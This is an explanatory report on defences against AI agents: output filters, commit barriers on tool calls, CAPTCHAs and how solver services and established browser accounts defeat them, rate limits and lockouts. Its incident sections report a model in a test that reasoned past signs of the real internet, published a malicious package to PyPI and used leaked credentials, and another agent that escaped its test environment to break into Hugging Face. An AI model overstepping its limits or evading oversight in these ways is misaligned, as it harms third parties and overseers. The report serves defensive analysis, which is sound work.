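StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 responses, compared with 64 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, and raised no more false alarms. The standard for being on time is lenient, because a filter meets it even if it reacts at the last word of the unsafe sentence. This makes the results hard to compare with the 18% figure, which measures how much text got out. A more aggressive version of StreamGuard, trained on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average, reacted on time in 95.1% of cases, but its false alarm rate rose to 6.8%.

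A service could have a filter check each token before releasing it, without a noticeable delay. The filters in the StreamGuard tests took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less time than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed to write one token. But if the filter flagged a later token, the tokens it had passed before that would already have been released.

Neither filter was tested on tool calls, which can be harmful without containing harmful language. A $500 payment to a fraudster reads just like a $500 payment to a plumber, so a filter trained on violent or hateful text has nothing to detect.

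### Commit barriers

Software can also let the text through but hold back the side effects of acting on it, which are changes in the world such as a sent email or a payment. A commit barrier is a point where software holds side effects until checks have passed.

Much of the recent work on these barriers comes from attempts to make agents faster. In speculative execution, the software saves time by guessing what an agent will do next and starting on it before the model has decided. If the guess is wrong, a weather lookup wastes a fraction of a cent, but a bank transfer can send money to the wrong person.

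Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, gives a formula for when an early start is worth it:

$$\text{expected value} = P \cdot S \cdot \lambda - (1-P)\cdot C$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the guess is right, $S$ the number of seconds saved, $\lambda$ the value of a second in dollars, and $C$ the cost of the tokens wasted if the guess is wrong. Suppose a guess is right 70% of the time, saves four seconds worth 3 cents each when right, and wastes 5 cents of tokens when wrong. Its expected value is 8.4 cents minus 1.5 cents, or 6.9 cents. With these values, the formula gives the same result for a lookup and for an email to a customer, because $C$ does not include the harm from a wrong email.

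Fareed therefore applies the formula only to steps that meet at least one of three conditions:

- The step has no side effects, as with a search or a model writing text.
- Repeating the step with the correct input overwrites the wrong result, as when a program updates a single record twice.
- Software can hold the side effect behind a commit barrier, for example by saving an email as a draft.

A tool that sends an email or charges a card as soon as the agent calls it meets none of these conditions, so the call has to wait even if the guess is good.

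Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *SPECMEM* to a looser version of the second condition, which requires only that an action be idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file is idempotent, but if the software deletes the wrong file, deleting the right one afterwards does not bring the first one back. Fareed's wording avoids this problem because it requires the corrected step to replace the wrong result. A developer who relied on the label "idempotent" in a tool's description would wrongly conclude that file deletion meets the condition.

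*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier for voice assistants that start work while the user is still talking. If someone says "Send the report to Anna, no, to Hannah", the assistant can look up both addresses right away, but it sends the email only after the user has finished and the model has moved on without changing the tool call. The researchers sorted the tools into safe and unsafe by hand. Their method made agents on commercial cloud models 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy.

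TomasuLLM, by Yu and colleagues, lets coding agents run more kinds of action early. It carries out each guessed action in a private copy of the files. When the agent requests that action, the system copies the result into the real project only if the files the action read have not changed since. It blocks network messages because they can't be undone once sent. On three sets of coding tasks, the agents worked 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast. An audit of 4,010 of the file checks found no wrongly accepted results.

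These barriers test whether the model will confirm an action, not whether the action is a good idea. If a prompt injection causes the agent to forward a customer list to a stranger, the model will confirm the email and the barrier will release it. To stop harmful actions like this, developers have to add another condition, such as a filter's approval, a spending limit or a person's consent.

OpenAI's tools let developers set such conditions. *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to put checks next to the tool that creates the side effect. Developers can also make a tool require approval, so that the software records the request without carrying it out and resumes once a person or a policy has decided. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends refusing the action if the review times out. But according to OpenAI, the automatic tool checks apply only to tools that developers define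 as functions, not to the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files, which can do some of the worst damage.

### What the SPECMEM simulation shows

SPECMEM guesses a user's next tool call from the same user's earlier ones. If someone checked Google's share price yesterday and asks for Apple's today, repeating yesterday's call would get only the company wrong. The same mistake in a bank transfer would send the money to yesterday's recipient.

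Song and colleagues simulated this risk with 14 tools that have irreversible side effects, such as moving money or deleting data, and seven harmless ones. Each run had 400 calls, about 45% of them to the risky tools. The software guessed that the user would repeat their last call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the target had changed. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Rule for starting early | Wrong irreversible actions | Harmless early starts |
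|---|---|---|
| Run every guess | 124 | 255 |
| Run a risky guess only if the old request is similar enough to the new one | 40 | 244 |
| Hold every call to a risky tool | 0 | 214 |

The zero follows from the strict rule itself, because software that never runs risky calls early cannot run a wrong one early, as Song and colleagues point out. The 124 and the 40 depend on how they set up the simulation, and would be lower for users who pay the same landlord every month. Under these assumptions, the strict rule made 41 correct calls per run wait for confirmation in order to prevent 124 wrong ones.

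A separate replay of benchmark tasks with a real model gives stronger evidence against the similarity rule. Some wrong guesses had similarity scores as high as 0.9995 out of 1, and with a threshold of 0.9, the software would still have run between 33% and 60% of the wrong guesses. Two requests can be identical except for a single name, which may be the only detail that matters.

Every tool in the simulation has the correct label. In practice, a tool called "get report" that also emails the report to a mailing list would pass as harmless if its developer had based the label on the tool's name.

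### Delay, leaks and actions

Full buffering, partial-text filters and commit barriers fail in different ways.

| | Full buffering | Partial-text filter | Commit barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The whole answer plus one check | A few milliseconds per token | None for harmless calls; risky calls wait for the checks |
| What it misses | Harm that the filter does not recognise | The same, plus text sent before the stop | Mislabelled tools and harmful actions that pass the checks |
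| Protection against leaked information | Yes, if the filter recognises it | Partial | None for text already sent |
| Protection against harmful actions | Yes, if the filter recognises them | Only if the stop comes before the tool call is complete | Yes, if the checks recognise them |

Reading the complete answer makes a filter only slightly more accurate. Across six public test sets in *Predict, Don't React*, StreamGuard, which checks an answer as it is being generated, had an average F1 score of 81.9, and the best filters that read complete answers had 83.6. The main advantage of buffering an answer is that none of it leaves the server until the filter has checked it.

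Holding back a response until it is complete affects people more than unattended agents. A person has nothing to read in the meantime, while an agent just starts its tool calls later, often by a fraction of a second. The delay is hardest to accommodate in voice assistants because, according to Hooper and colleagues, a conversation feels natural only if the reply comes within about a second. OpenAI delays the stream only for users who appear to be breaking its policies, which spares everyone else the wait but requires OpenAI to identify the right users.

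Commit barriers protect information only if the developer treats every outgoing request as a possible leak. A web search for a patient's name and diagnosis only reads data, but it reveals both to the search company. Similarly, the address of a requested page can carry a stolen password to whoever runs the site. A barrier that lets all read-only calls run early would let both through. Blocking outgoing network messages until the checks pass, as TomasuLLM does, would prevent these leaks, but an agent that spends most of its time searching the web would then gain little from starting early.

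## Do CAPTCHAs still keep automated visitors out?

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to let people in and keep programs out. The name is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". CAPTCHAs still hinder some AI agents, but attackers can buy solutions for half a cent or less each. Many websites now score the visitor's browser instead of setting a puzzle, and an agent can pass that check if it uses a browser that the scoring service already trusts.

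### From puzzles to scores

Unlike retraction, a CAPTCHA relies on a task that people do better than software, such as reading warped letters or spotting a bus in a blurry photo. It stops working once software can do the task as well as people.

*Perceptual Gaps* (2026) lists the three most common types of CAPTCHA: reading distorted text, picking out pictures of a particular object, and solving a simple logic task, such as fitting a missing piece into an image. Text puzzles were the first type that software could solve reliably. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks on them with success rates above 94%.

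CAPTCHAs based on photographs kept automated visitors out for longer. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) traces the attacks on reCAPTCHA v2, Google's picture puzzle. An early attack solved about 71% of the image challenges, and a 2020 system solved 83%. In 2024, another team's software passed every session, although it skipped puzzles about objects it had not learned to recognise.

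Puzzles like these are challenge-based defences. Risk-scored defences assess the visitor's browser, account and behaviour instead of setting a puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, gives each visit a score between 0.0 and 1.0, and the website's owner decides how to use it. The default threshold is 0.5. Turnstile, from the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, checks the browser in the background and shows the visitor at most a tick box. Some products combine the two approaches. The "invisible" version of reCAPTCHA v2, for instance, assesses the visit first and shows a picture puzzle only if the result is unclear.

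According to Ousat and colleagues, providers moved to scores mainly because puzzles drive customers away. A score can also draw on a whole visit rather than a single moment. They looked for four common defences on the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites and found at least one on 35,786. Two-thirds of these sites used reCAPTCHA v3, a quarter used reCAPTCHA v2, 5% used Turnstile and 3% used hCaptcha, another puzzle service. The true totals are probably higher, since many sites load a CAPTCHA only on their login or sign-up page.

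### What attackers can buy

*Broken Gates* tests these four defences on live login pages that the researchers built. They first tried seven solver services, companies that pass CAPTCHAs for a fee. The customer's program sends the service the details of the test and gets back a token, a code meant to prove to the website that the visitor passed. Some services employ people to solve the puzzles, some use software, and some use both.

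The researchers ran 100 trials for each defence that a service supported. They counted a trial as a success only if the defence's own provider accepted the token. For reCAPTCHA v3, the score also had to be above 0.5.

| Defence | Services offering it | Success rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2, tick box | 7 of 7 | 100% | 49 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v2, invisible | 7 of 7 | 100% | 53 seconds |
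| hCaptcha, easy puzzles | 2 of 7 | 100% | 55 seconds |
| hCaptcha, hard puzzles | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% | 93 seconds |
| Turnstile, tick box | 6 of 7 | 100% | 14 seconds |
| Turnstile, invisible | 6 of 7 | 100% | 17 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0 to 63%, average 23% | 18 seconds |

Ousat and colleagues conclude that solver services defeat puzzles but struggle with defences that score the visitor. Their results support this for reCAPTCHA v3 but not for Turnstile, which also sets no puzzle but accepted every token. Whether a defence without a puzzle stops the services therefore depends on what it checks instead.

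The researchers think reCAPTCHA v3 does better because a token from a solver service comes from the service's own browser session, which has little history for Google to judge. Three services returned tokens within seconds, but none of the tokens scored above 0.5. The most successful service succeeded 63% of the time and took about 40 seconds per attempt, so the researchers think it may use real browsers.

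Speed also gives some indication of how the services solve puzzles. On reCAPTCHA v2, the fastest two took between 7 and 11 seconds and the slowest took up to 132. The researchers attribute the fast answers to software and the slow ones to human workers or real browsers. If they are right, some "automated" visitors pass because a person takes the test for them, and no puzzle can prevent that, however hard it is for machines.

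### What the score trusts

The researchers also tested eight AI agents. Six were ready-made products, which had 20 attempts at each login page. Perplexity's Comet refused to fill in the login forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. Manus, a general-purpose agent that runs in the cloud, tried but never got through. The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern, which have built-in CAPTCHA-solving software, got past reCAPTCHA v2 and hCaptcha, although there were some harder hCaptcha puzzles that no agent solved.

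Only NanoBrowser consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3. It is a browser extension, so it worked inside a real person's copy of Chrome, signed in to that person's Google account. To test whether this was why it passed, the researchers took four agents they could run on their own computers and changed only the browser. Each agent made 20 attempts in each condition. The table shows how many of the four passed.

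| Defence | Agent's own browser | Chrome, private window | Chrome, new Google account | Chrome, established Google account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| reCAPTCHA v2, invisible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Turnstile, invisible | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On reCAPTCHA v3, every visit without the established account scored 0.1, while successful visits with it scored between 0.7 and 1.0. The few failures with the account occurred because the agent did not finish logging in, not because Google rejected it. Raising the pass mark would not help much, since the agents scored as well as genuine users do.

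Agents needed the established account to pass invisible reCAPTCHA v2, but the account didn't guarantee a pass. *Broken Gates* states at one point that the account got every agent past both versions of reCAPTCHA, but its detailed results show that two of the four agents still failed v2. Whether an agent passed Turnstile depended on whether the browser was a genuine copy of Chrome and on how the agent's software operated the page, not on the account.

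Agents with better language models completed the login more often, but they did not get a higher trust score from Google. The researchers ran two agents with four models, making 100 attempts with each combination. Each combination completed the login in 55% to 99% of its attempts, and every completed login scored at least 0.9.

reCAPTCHA v3 appears to give high scores to a browser and account with a long record of ordinary use. That record was a reasonable sign of a person when people did nearly all of the browsing in such browsers. But an agent that works in the same browser inherits the record, much as the browser extensions in *Mind the Web* inherited their users' camera permissions, so the score stays high under the replacement test.

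The score also has little to do with whether the visitor is honest. An airline's site may reject a cloud agent that a customer has asked to book a flight, because the agent's browser has no history, while an attacker's agent gets through if it uses an established account. Because agents did all the clicking, the experiments do not show how people fare in new or private browsers, and the score of 0.1 may reflect the agent as well as the missing history.

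### Why tests of reCAPTCHA v3 disagree

These results explain how one test can correctly find that reCAPTCHA v3 catches nearly every agent while another correctly finds that it catches almost none. If *Broken Gates* had tested agents only in new browsers, it would have reported a detection rate of 100%. If it had tested them only with the established account, it would have reported that Google rejected no agent that finished the form. Any ranking of bot defences needs to state which browsers and accounts the agents used, especially if its publisher sells one of the products.

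Ousat and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which software learned to move the mouse in a way that earned a passing score, with success rates of 97.4% and 99.6%. Those results suggest that Google was judging behaviour, while in *Broken Gates* the account seems to matter much more. Google does not publish how it calculates the score, and the method may have changed since the earlier studies.

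*Broken Gates* also has limits. An established account comes with cookies, saved site data and a browsing history, and the researchers did not test these separately. They used only desktop Chrome and their own test pages. They made hundreds of attempts with the established account, whereas someone trying out stolen passwords may make millions. Such heavy use might well lower the account's score, but the researchers did not test this.

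To fix the weakness, the researchers recommend tying trust to something an attacker cannot move to another machine, such as a check built into the device. Android and Apple devices already offer such checks. These would probably make it harder to run thousands of agents on one account, but they would not stop a single agent on its user's own phone, and they could shut out people with old or unusual devices. If agents identified themselves openly, which a later section covers, sites would not have to guess which visitors are automated.

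### The Mythos 5 episode

The ready-made agents that passed puzzles in *Broken Gates* had special software for solving them. An agent without such software can get stuck for a long time, as one did at Anthropic in 2026.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computers. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. It found a document instructing the company's employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to create a malicious package with that name and upload it to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed.

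The model needed a PyPI account, and the registration page had an hCaptcha check. Anthropic later released a 1,022-page transcript of the model's reasoning and actions. Hundreds of those pages deal with getting past the CAPTCHA, according to *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting. At one point, the model easily read five letters from an image, but the hCaptcha check remained incomplete.

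Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes a description of another attempt, in which the model had to find the shape that did not match the others. It kept returning to the same images and reconsidering its conclusions until the puzzle expired, and then had to start again.

The model eventually got its PyPI account, though news coverage focused on its struggle with the CAPTCHA, and *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that the test had "stumped" it. In a more detailed analysis in September, Anthropic reported that the model found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, registered, and published three versions of the malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, about an hour after it appeared. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new software. One of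 them leaked its login details to the model, which used them to enter the company's live database.

The CAPTCHA was only one of several obstacles. The model settled on its plan by about action 69 and published the package around action 1,400. According to Anthropic's timeline, it spent most of actions 85 to 560 looking for an email provider and then for a phone number, which some providers required. It also looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. Anthropic's July report describes the email and phone problems but does not mention the CAPTCHA. Together, the checks delayed the model by more than 1,300 actions, but it is hard to say how much of that delay the CAPTCHA caused.

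A delay like this could help if someone were watching, because a program that repeatedly fails the same test is easy to notice. Nobody stopped the run, and Anthropic discovered the incident only when it reviewed old transcripts in July.

The registration page also contained a clue that the model was not in a simulation. At action 81, the model noted that the bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it recognised that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated and carried on. When Anthropic replayed parts of the transcript with an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. A CAPTCHA includes no such statement, so an agent can treat it as part of the task.

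### Seeing the answer but missing the spot

Many models can recognise the right object in a puzzle but have trouble clicking on it. Fehrensen and Hubler (2026) tested this in *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM*, using ten puzzles of each type from sites whose visitors often switch off JavaScript to avoid tracking. These sites cannot easily observe a visitor's browser or mouse movements, so they rely on the puzzle alone.

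| Puzzle | GPT-4o | Grok 4.20, with reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Simple image-processing script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click inside the one circle with a gap | 20% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Turn a picture until it fits its surroundings | 10% | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| Choose the squares that contain insects | 80% | 90% | 100% | Not suitable |

In one circle puzzle, Grok correctly described the target as a cyan ring in the lower middle of the image but gave coordinates that missed it. Its answers were off by 97 pixels on average, while the puzzle allowed an error of 30. On the turning puzzle, GPT-4o and Grok did no better than guessing among the eight possible angles. They did much better when the researchers showed them all eight versions and asked which one looked right.

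With its reasoning mode off, Grok found the insects but often gave the wrong square numbers, including a square 10 in a grid of nine. It solved one of the ten puzzles in this mode, compared with nine when reasoning was on.

The script for the turning puzzle solved it in 0.006 seconds, while Gemini took 67 seconds. When the researchers gave the models the script's answers, GPT-4o and Grok passed them on and scored 100%, but Gemini rejected two of the ten correct answers. In one of those two cases, the pieces fitted best at about 129 degrees, but the site accepted only multiples of 45, so the script correctly proposed 135. Gemini detected the slight misfit and chose 315 instead. Pogorelec (2026) covered this result for the news site Help Net Security in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*.

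Ten puzzles per type is a small sample, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The researchers chose GPT-4o because OpenAI's newer models do not let users switch off random variation in the answers. *CaptchaArena* (2026) is a much larger comparison, in which two people attempted 4,000 puzzles between them. Its researchers also trained an agent on CAPTCHAs, which solved 71.7% on average, 23.6 percentage points less than the people.

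Four types of puzzle accounted for more than half of the gap between people and the agent. People placed a dot in the right spot every time, while the agent did so 16.1% of the time. On slider puzzles, people succeeded 99.5% of the time and the agent 42.2%. The agent was also 77.3 percentage points behind when counting dice and 63.9 points behind when selecting patches of an image.

With several tries, the agent's success rate rose from 42.2% to 91% on slider puzzles but reached only 43.2% on puzzles that required placing a dot. A site that allows unlimited retries therefore loses much of the protection a slider puzzle offers.

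Training can also reduce the weakness. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), researchers trained an agent on examples of correcting its own mistakes, and its average success rate across seven types of CAPTCHA rose from 62.9% to 71.9%. It improved most on sliders, by almost 22 percentage points. Schneier also mentions unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a game that parodies CAPTCHAs. If the reports are true, the newest models may already have overcome much of the difficulty, although the game has no hidden checks on the browser.

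### A solver that improves with use

A website can respond to a successful attack by introducing new objects or altering its pictures. Salman and Bicakci built a solver that adapts to both kinds of change. It combines a small, fast image classifier with a slower model that understands both pictures and text. The classifier looks at each square first and passes it on if it is unsure. This happened with 30% of the images, so the average time per image was

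$$4.4 + 0.30 \times 225 = 71.9 \text{ milliseconds}$$

where 4.4 and 225 milliseconds are the times that the classifier and the slower model take.

The combination correctly identified 85.4% of individual pictures showing 16 kinds of object, such as buses and bridges. On Google's demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2, the solver passed all 100 sessions. It solved 87.9% of the puzzles on the first try and the rest on later tries, which the page allowed. The median session took 35 seconds.

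The solver improves because the classifier trains on the slower model's answers. At first, the classifier could not recognise taxis. After training on ten pictures, roughly what two puzzles provide, it recognised 96% of taxis on average. Boats were harder because a rowing boat looks so different from a yacht, and the classifier reached only 48% with the few pictures available. Learning new objects also reduced its accuracy on the old ones, from 83.1% to about 76% after it learned taxis from five pictures, and to about 66% after it learned boats.

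The researchers then tested a defense that a website could use, making tiny changes to the pictures to fool the classifier. Its accuracy fell from 83.1% to zero, but the same changes barely affected the slower model, which dropped from 78.7% to 75.0%. When the classifier was trained on the altered pictures, labeled with the slower model's answers, its accuracy on them recovered to 65%.

In a simulation of a year-long contest, the website introduced new changes every month and the solver retrained each time. The solver recovered to between 60% and 64% on average, even when the slower model labelled only about 70% of the training pictures correctly. A website therefore cannot assume that a bot that fails today will still fail next month. The simulation used stored pictures, though, and a real website could also change the type of puzzle, limit retries or block the visitor for other reasons.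 Salman and Bicakci found their slower model too imprecise to teach the classifier one common type of puzzle, in which visitors mark every square that a single large object touches.

### A price per attempt

If anyone can buy a solution, a CAPTCHA is more a small charge than a barrier. The services in *Broken Gates* cost between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 solutions. At those prices, CAPTCHAs would add no more than $5 to the cost of creating the thousand new accounts in the first section's example.

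Even a small charge can make an attack unprofitable if most attempts fail. Let $p$ be the price of one solution and $s$ the share of attempts that bring the attacker something of value. The CAPTCHA then adds

$$\frac{p}{s}$$

to the cost of each success. Suppose someone is trying stolen passwords on a shopping site. If one in 200 works, the CAPTCHA adds between 2 cents and $1 per stolen account, which will deter few attackers. If only one in 10,000 works, it adds between $1 and $50, which may be more than the account is worth.

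The price also depends on the puzzle. AZCaptcha, the cheapest service, doesn't solve hCaptcha or Turnstile. The two services that solve hCaptcha charge roughly $1.50 to $3 per 1,000 puzzles across all the types they solve, and one of them failed 42% of the hard puzzles. Using a commercial AI model directly costs more. Salman and Bicakci cite a solver based on GPT-4o that cost $2.40 per 100 puzzles, or $24 per 1,000. An attacker with an AI agent may therefore still find it cheaper to pay a solver service.

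The main expense in passing reCAPTCHA v3 is obtaining an established account. Ousat and colleagues argue that passing is almost free once the attacker has one, so the average cost per attempt depends on how often the attacker can reuse it. If an account cost $20, it would have to last for 4,000 attempts to bring the cost down to half a cent each, the price of the most expensive puzzle solutions. If Google lowered the account's score after 100 attempts, each would cost 20 cents. How closely Google watches for reuse may therefore matter more than how hard an account is to get.

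CAPTCHAs burden people too, mostly by taking their time. If a puzzle takes ten seconds, a thousand visitors spend nearly three hours on it in total, while an attacker pays at most $5 for a thousand puzzles. Even the two people in *CaptchaArena*, who solved 200 puzzles a day, got almost one in 20 wrong on the first try. Making the puzzles harder for software would probably make them harder for people as well, particularly those with poor eyesight. Audio versions are meant to help these users, but Ousat and colleagues cite research showing that ordinary speech-recognition software can solve the audio puzzles too.

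Risk scores save people time but require the website or its provider to observe them. Visitors who block tracking may give the service less information to judge, and the darknet sites in Fehrensen and Hubler's study cannot use such scores without losing visitors who have switched JavaScript off. Some websites instead require the visitor's computer to complete a short calculation, which works more like a rate limit than a test of who is visiting.

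## Do rate limits and waiting periods still slow anyone down?

A rate limit restricts how many requests a visitor can make in a given time, while a waiting period forces a pause before a particular action. Both still slow a single AI agent, but they do much less against an attacker who spreads the work across many accounts or has no reason to hurry.

### How a token bucket works

Websites often limit requests with a token bucket. Each visitor has a bucket that holds up to $b$ tokens, and every request uses one. The server adds $r$ tokens per second until the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty, the server rejects the request or makes it wait. These tokens are counters, unrelated to the word fragments that language models process.

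A visitor who starts with a full bucket can spend those $b$ tokens plus whatever the server adds. In $t$ seconds, the number of requests that pass is therefore at most

$$b + rt$$

Suppose an online catalogue allows one page a second with a burst of 60, because people sometimes open a dozen search results at once. In an hour, one account can load

$$60 + 1 \times 3{,}600 = 3{,}660$$

pages. A person who reads one page a minute loads 60 and never notices the limit. An agent can use the full allowance, and 50 agents with an account each can load 183,000 pages. The person would need 3,050 hours to read that many.

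### Capacity, patience and getting noticed

Some rate limits protect the server's capacity, and these work the same way whether a person or a program is using the account. If the catalogue's server can deliver 500 pages a second, the limit stops any one account from taking more than a small share for long. Fifty accounts at full speed would take a tenth of the capacity, which would be a nuisance but wouldn't cause an outage.

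The same limit works badly as a way to stop people from copying the catalogue. Copying a million pages through a single account takes 11.6 days. Few people would keep at it that long, but a program will, and with 50 accounts it finishes in about five and a half hours.

Lorica (2026) argues in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* that a human attacker has limited time and attention, while an agent can try thousands of approaches and drop the failures with little effort. For example, Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, describes an attack on the AI search company Perplexity in which the attacker's agent marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, then returned to 19 of them in later tasks to try something new.

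A slow pace also gives the operator time to notice the copying. If someone at the catalogue reviews the logs every morning, they have 11 chances to spot a single account copying the site. If 50 accounts split the copying, it may be over before the next review.

### Addresses, accounts and principals

A stricter limit does not solve the problem of multiple accounts. To hold 50 accounts to a total of 3,660 pages an hour, the catalogue would have to limit each one to 73, barely more than the person reads. If an attacker had 5,000 accounts, the limit would have to be less than one page an hour per account.

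It matters more what the limit counts. Perplexity's attacker wanted cloud credentials that would give access to the models on Amazon Bedrock, and sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. To avoid blocks, the attacker kept switching between more than 40 accounts, registered with throwaway emails, and some 290 internet addresses, which belonged to proxies (other computers that pass on the traffic). The table applies the catalogue's limit to this attack, on the assumption that the attacker used all the accounts and addresses in those 13 minutes and divided the requests evenly.

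| What the limit counts | Requests from each | Allowed for each | Total that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address (290) | 166 | 840 | 48,000 |
| Account (40) | 1,200 | 840 | 33,600 |
| Principal (1) | 48,000 | 840 | 840 |

Counting by address would have had no effect, while counting by principal would have blocked 98% of the requests.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting answers from its language model, Claude, to train their own models. They generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. An ordinary user who sends 20 messages a day reaches that number in about a month, so the activity looks suspicious only to someone who knows the accounts are connected.

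Accounts are much easier to count than the principals behind them. Accounts are cheap, even on sites that use CAPTCHAs. A site can require a payment card or a verified phone number, but attackers can obtain several of these, and honest visitors give up some privacy. Signed agent identities, which a later section covers, could at least show which requests come from the same operator.

### How fast recent attacks were

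Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In the report's example of finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results.

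At the campaign's peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported the speed as thousands of requests per second and corrected this a day later. Human hackers could not match even the corrected pace, but a busy website handles far more traffic. Each target may also have received only a fraction of the requests, because the group attacked several organisations at once.

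Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. A model provider is well placed to notice such a campaign because it receives the model requests for every target, while each target sees only the part of the attack aimed at it.

Some attacks in 2026 were much slower. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes an intruder that AWS observed on a decoy server. Within 348 milliseconds of receiving descriptions of the server's tools, the intruder picked out the one that returned cloud credentials, but then it averaged only one action every eight seconds. AWS is moderately confident that the intruder was an AI agent, since a person would have needed longer to understand unfamiliar tools, but a carefully written script could have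 been as fast.

In July 2026, an agent that had escaped from its closed test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions for each day.

| Incident | Activity | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, first large sweep | 48,000 requests in 13 minutes | 62 a second |
| Perplexity, two bursts the next day | 9,300 and 12,700 requests in 15 minutes each | 10 and 14 a second |
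| Perplexity, guesses at file names | 3,681 failed lookups in 14 hours | 4 a minute |
| AWS decoy | 94 actions in 12.7 minutes | 7 a minute |
| Hugging Face, busiest day | 7,677 actions in 24 hours | 5 a minute |

Markovic also reports more than 200 requests a second for the first sweep, which must have been a brief peak. The last two rows count actions, and one action can involve many requests, so the traffic may have been heavier than those rows show.

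Even so, a limit of one request a second would probably have interfered only with the sweeps against Perplexity. The Hugging Face agent gained more from working without a break than from speed. It carried out about 17,600 actions in four and a half days. A person taking one action a minute for eight hours a day would have needed 37 days.

Checks that work at any speed stopped the attacker at Perplexity. The company reports that its servers verified each user's permissions and each outgoing web address, and that none of the attempts to reach credentials or other users' data succeeded. A server that checks permissions correctly will reject an unauthorised request even if it is the 48,000th.

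### Delays that cost nothing to wait out

A waiting period works only if something can go wrong for the attacker in the meantime. An agent's software does not have to call the model again until the timer runs out, so waiting uses almost no compute. The software can also wait in many sessions at once. A ten-second pause before each download limits one session to 360 files an hour, but 50 parallel sessions can download 18,000.

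Lockouts slow down password guessing. If five wrong attempts lock an account for 15 minutes, an attacker can make 480 guesses a day, enough to try every four-digit PIN in 21 days. Few people would type PINs for three weeks, but a program can run that long. If the account instead locked permanently after ten wrong guesses, the attacker's chance of success would be one in a thousand, however long the program ran.

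Lockouts usually count failures on each account separately. An attacker who tries one common password on 100,000 accounts causes at most one failure on each and locks none of them. If one user in a thousand has chosen that password, the attacker gets into 100 accounts.

Cooling-off periods hold an action for hours or days, as when a bank delays the first transfer to a new recipient. A person may use the time to think again. An agent that a prompt injection has misled will not, unless its software prompts it to check again, so the protection has to come from someone else. If the chance that the account's owner notices and cancels the transfer is $q$ in any hour, the transfer survives $n$ hours with probability

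$$(1-q)^n$$

If the chance $q$ of someone catching a fraudulent transfer is 5% each hour, the transfer gets through a 24-hour delay 29% of the time. If nobody is watching, $q$ is zero and the transfer always gets through. The bank can raise $q$ by messaging the owner, but only if the message reaches a person rather than an inbox the agent manages.

Some dialog boxes keep a button such as "Install" inactive for a second or two, which gives people time to read and prevents accidental clicks. An agent may not use that time to read, and its software can click as soon as the button becomes active.

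The delay can still prevent accidental clicks. An agent that works from screenshots acts on an image that may be several seconds old. If a dialog box appears in the meantime, a click meant for the page may land on "Install". An inactive button would ignore the click, but only if the delay is longer than the time between the agent's screenshot and its click. A delay designed for human reflexes may be too short.

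### Proof-of-work

A site can also require a visitor's computer to do a short calculation for each request, called proof-of-work, as the sites at the end of the previous section do. The server sends a random string, and the computer searches for a number that, combined with the string, produces a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint of data) beginning with $k$ binary zeros. The computer has to find this number by trial and error, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average, while the server checks the answer by computing one hash.

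A puzzle with $k = 20$ takes about a million attempts. A phone that makes 500,000 attempts a second solves it in two seconds, while a graphics processor that makes a billion a second takes one millisecond. A puzzle slow enough to annoy someone with an old phone therefore barely delays an attacker with the right hardware.

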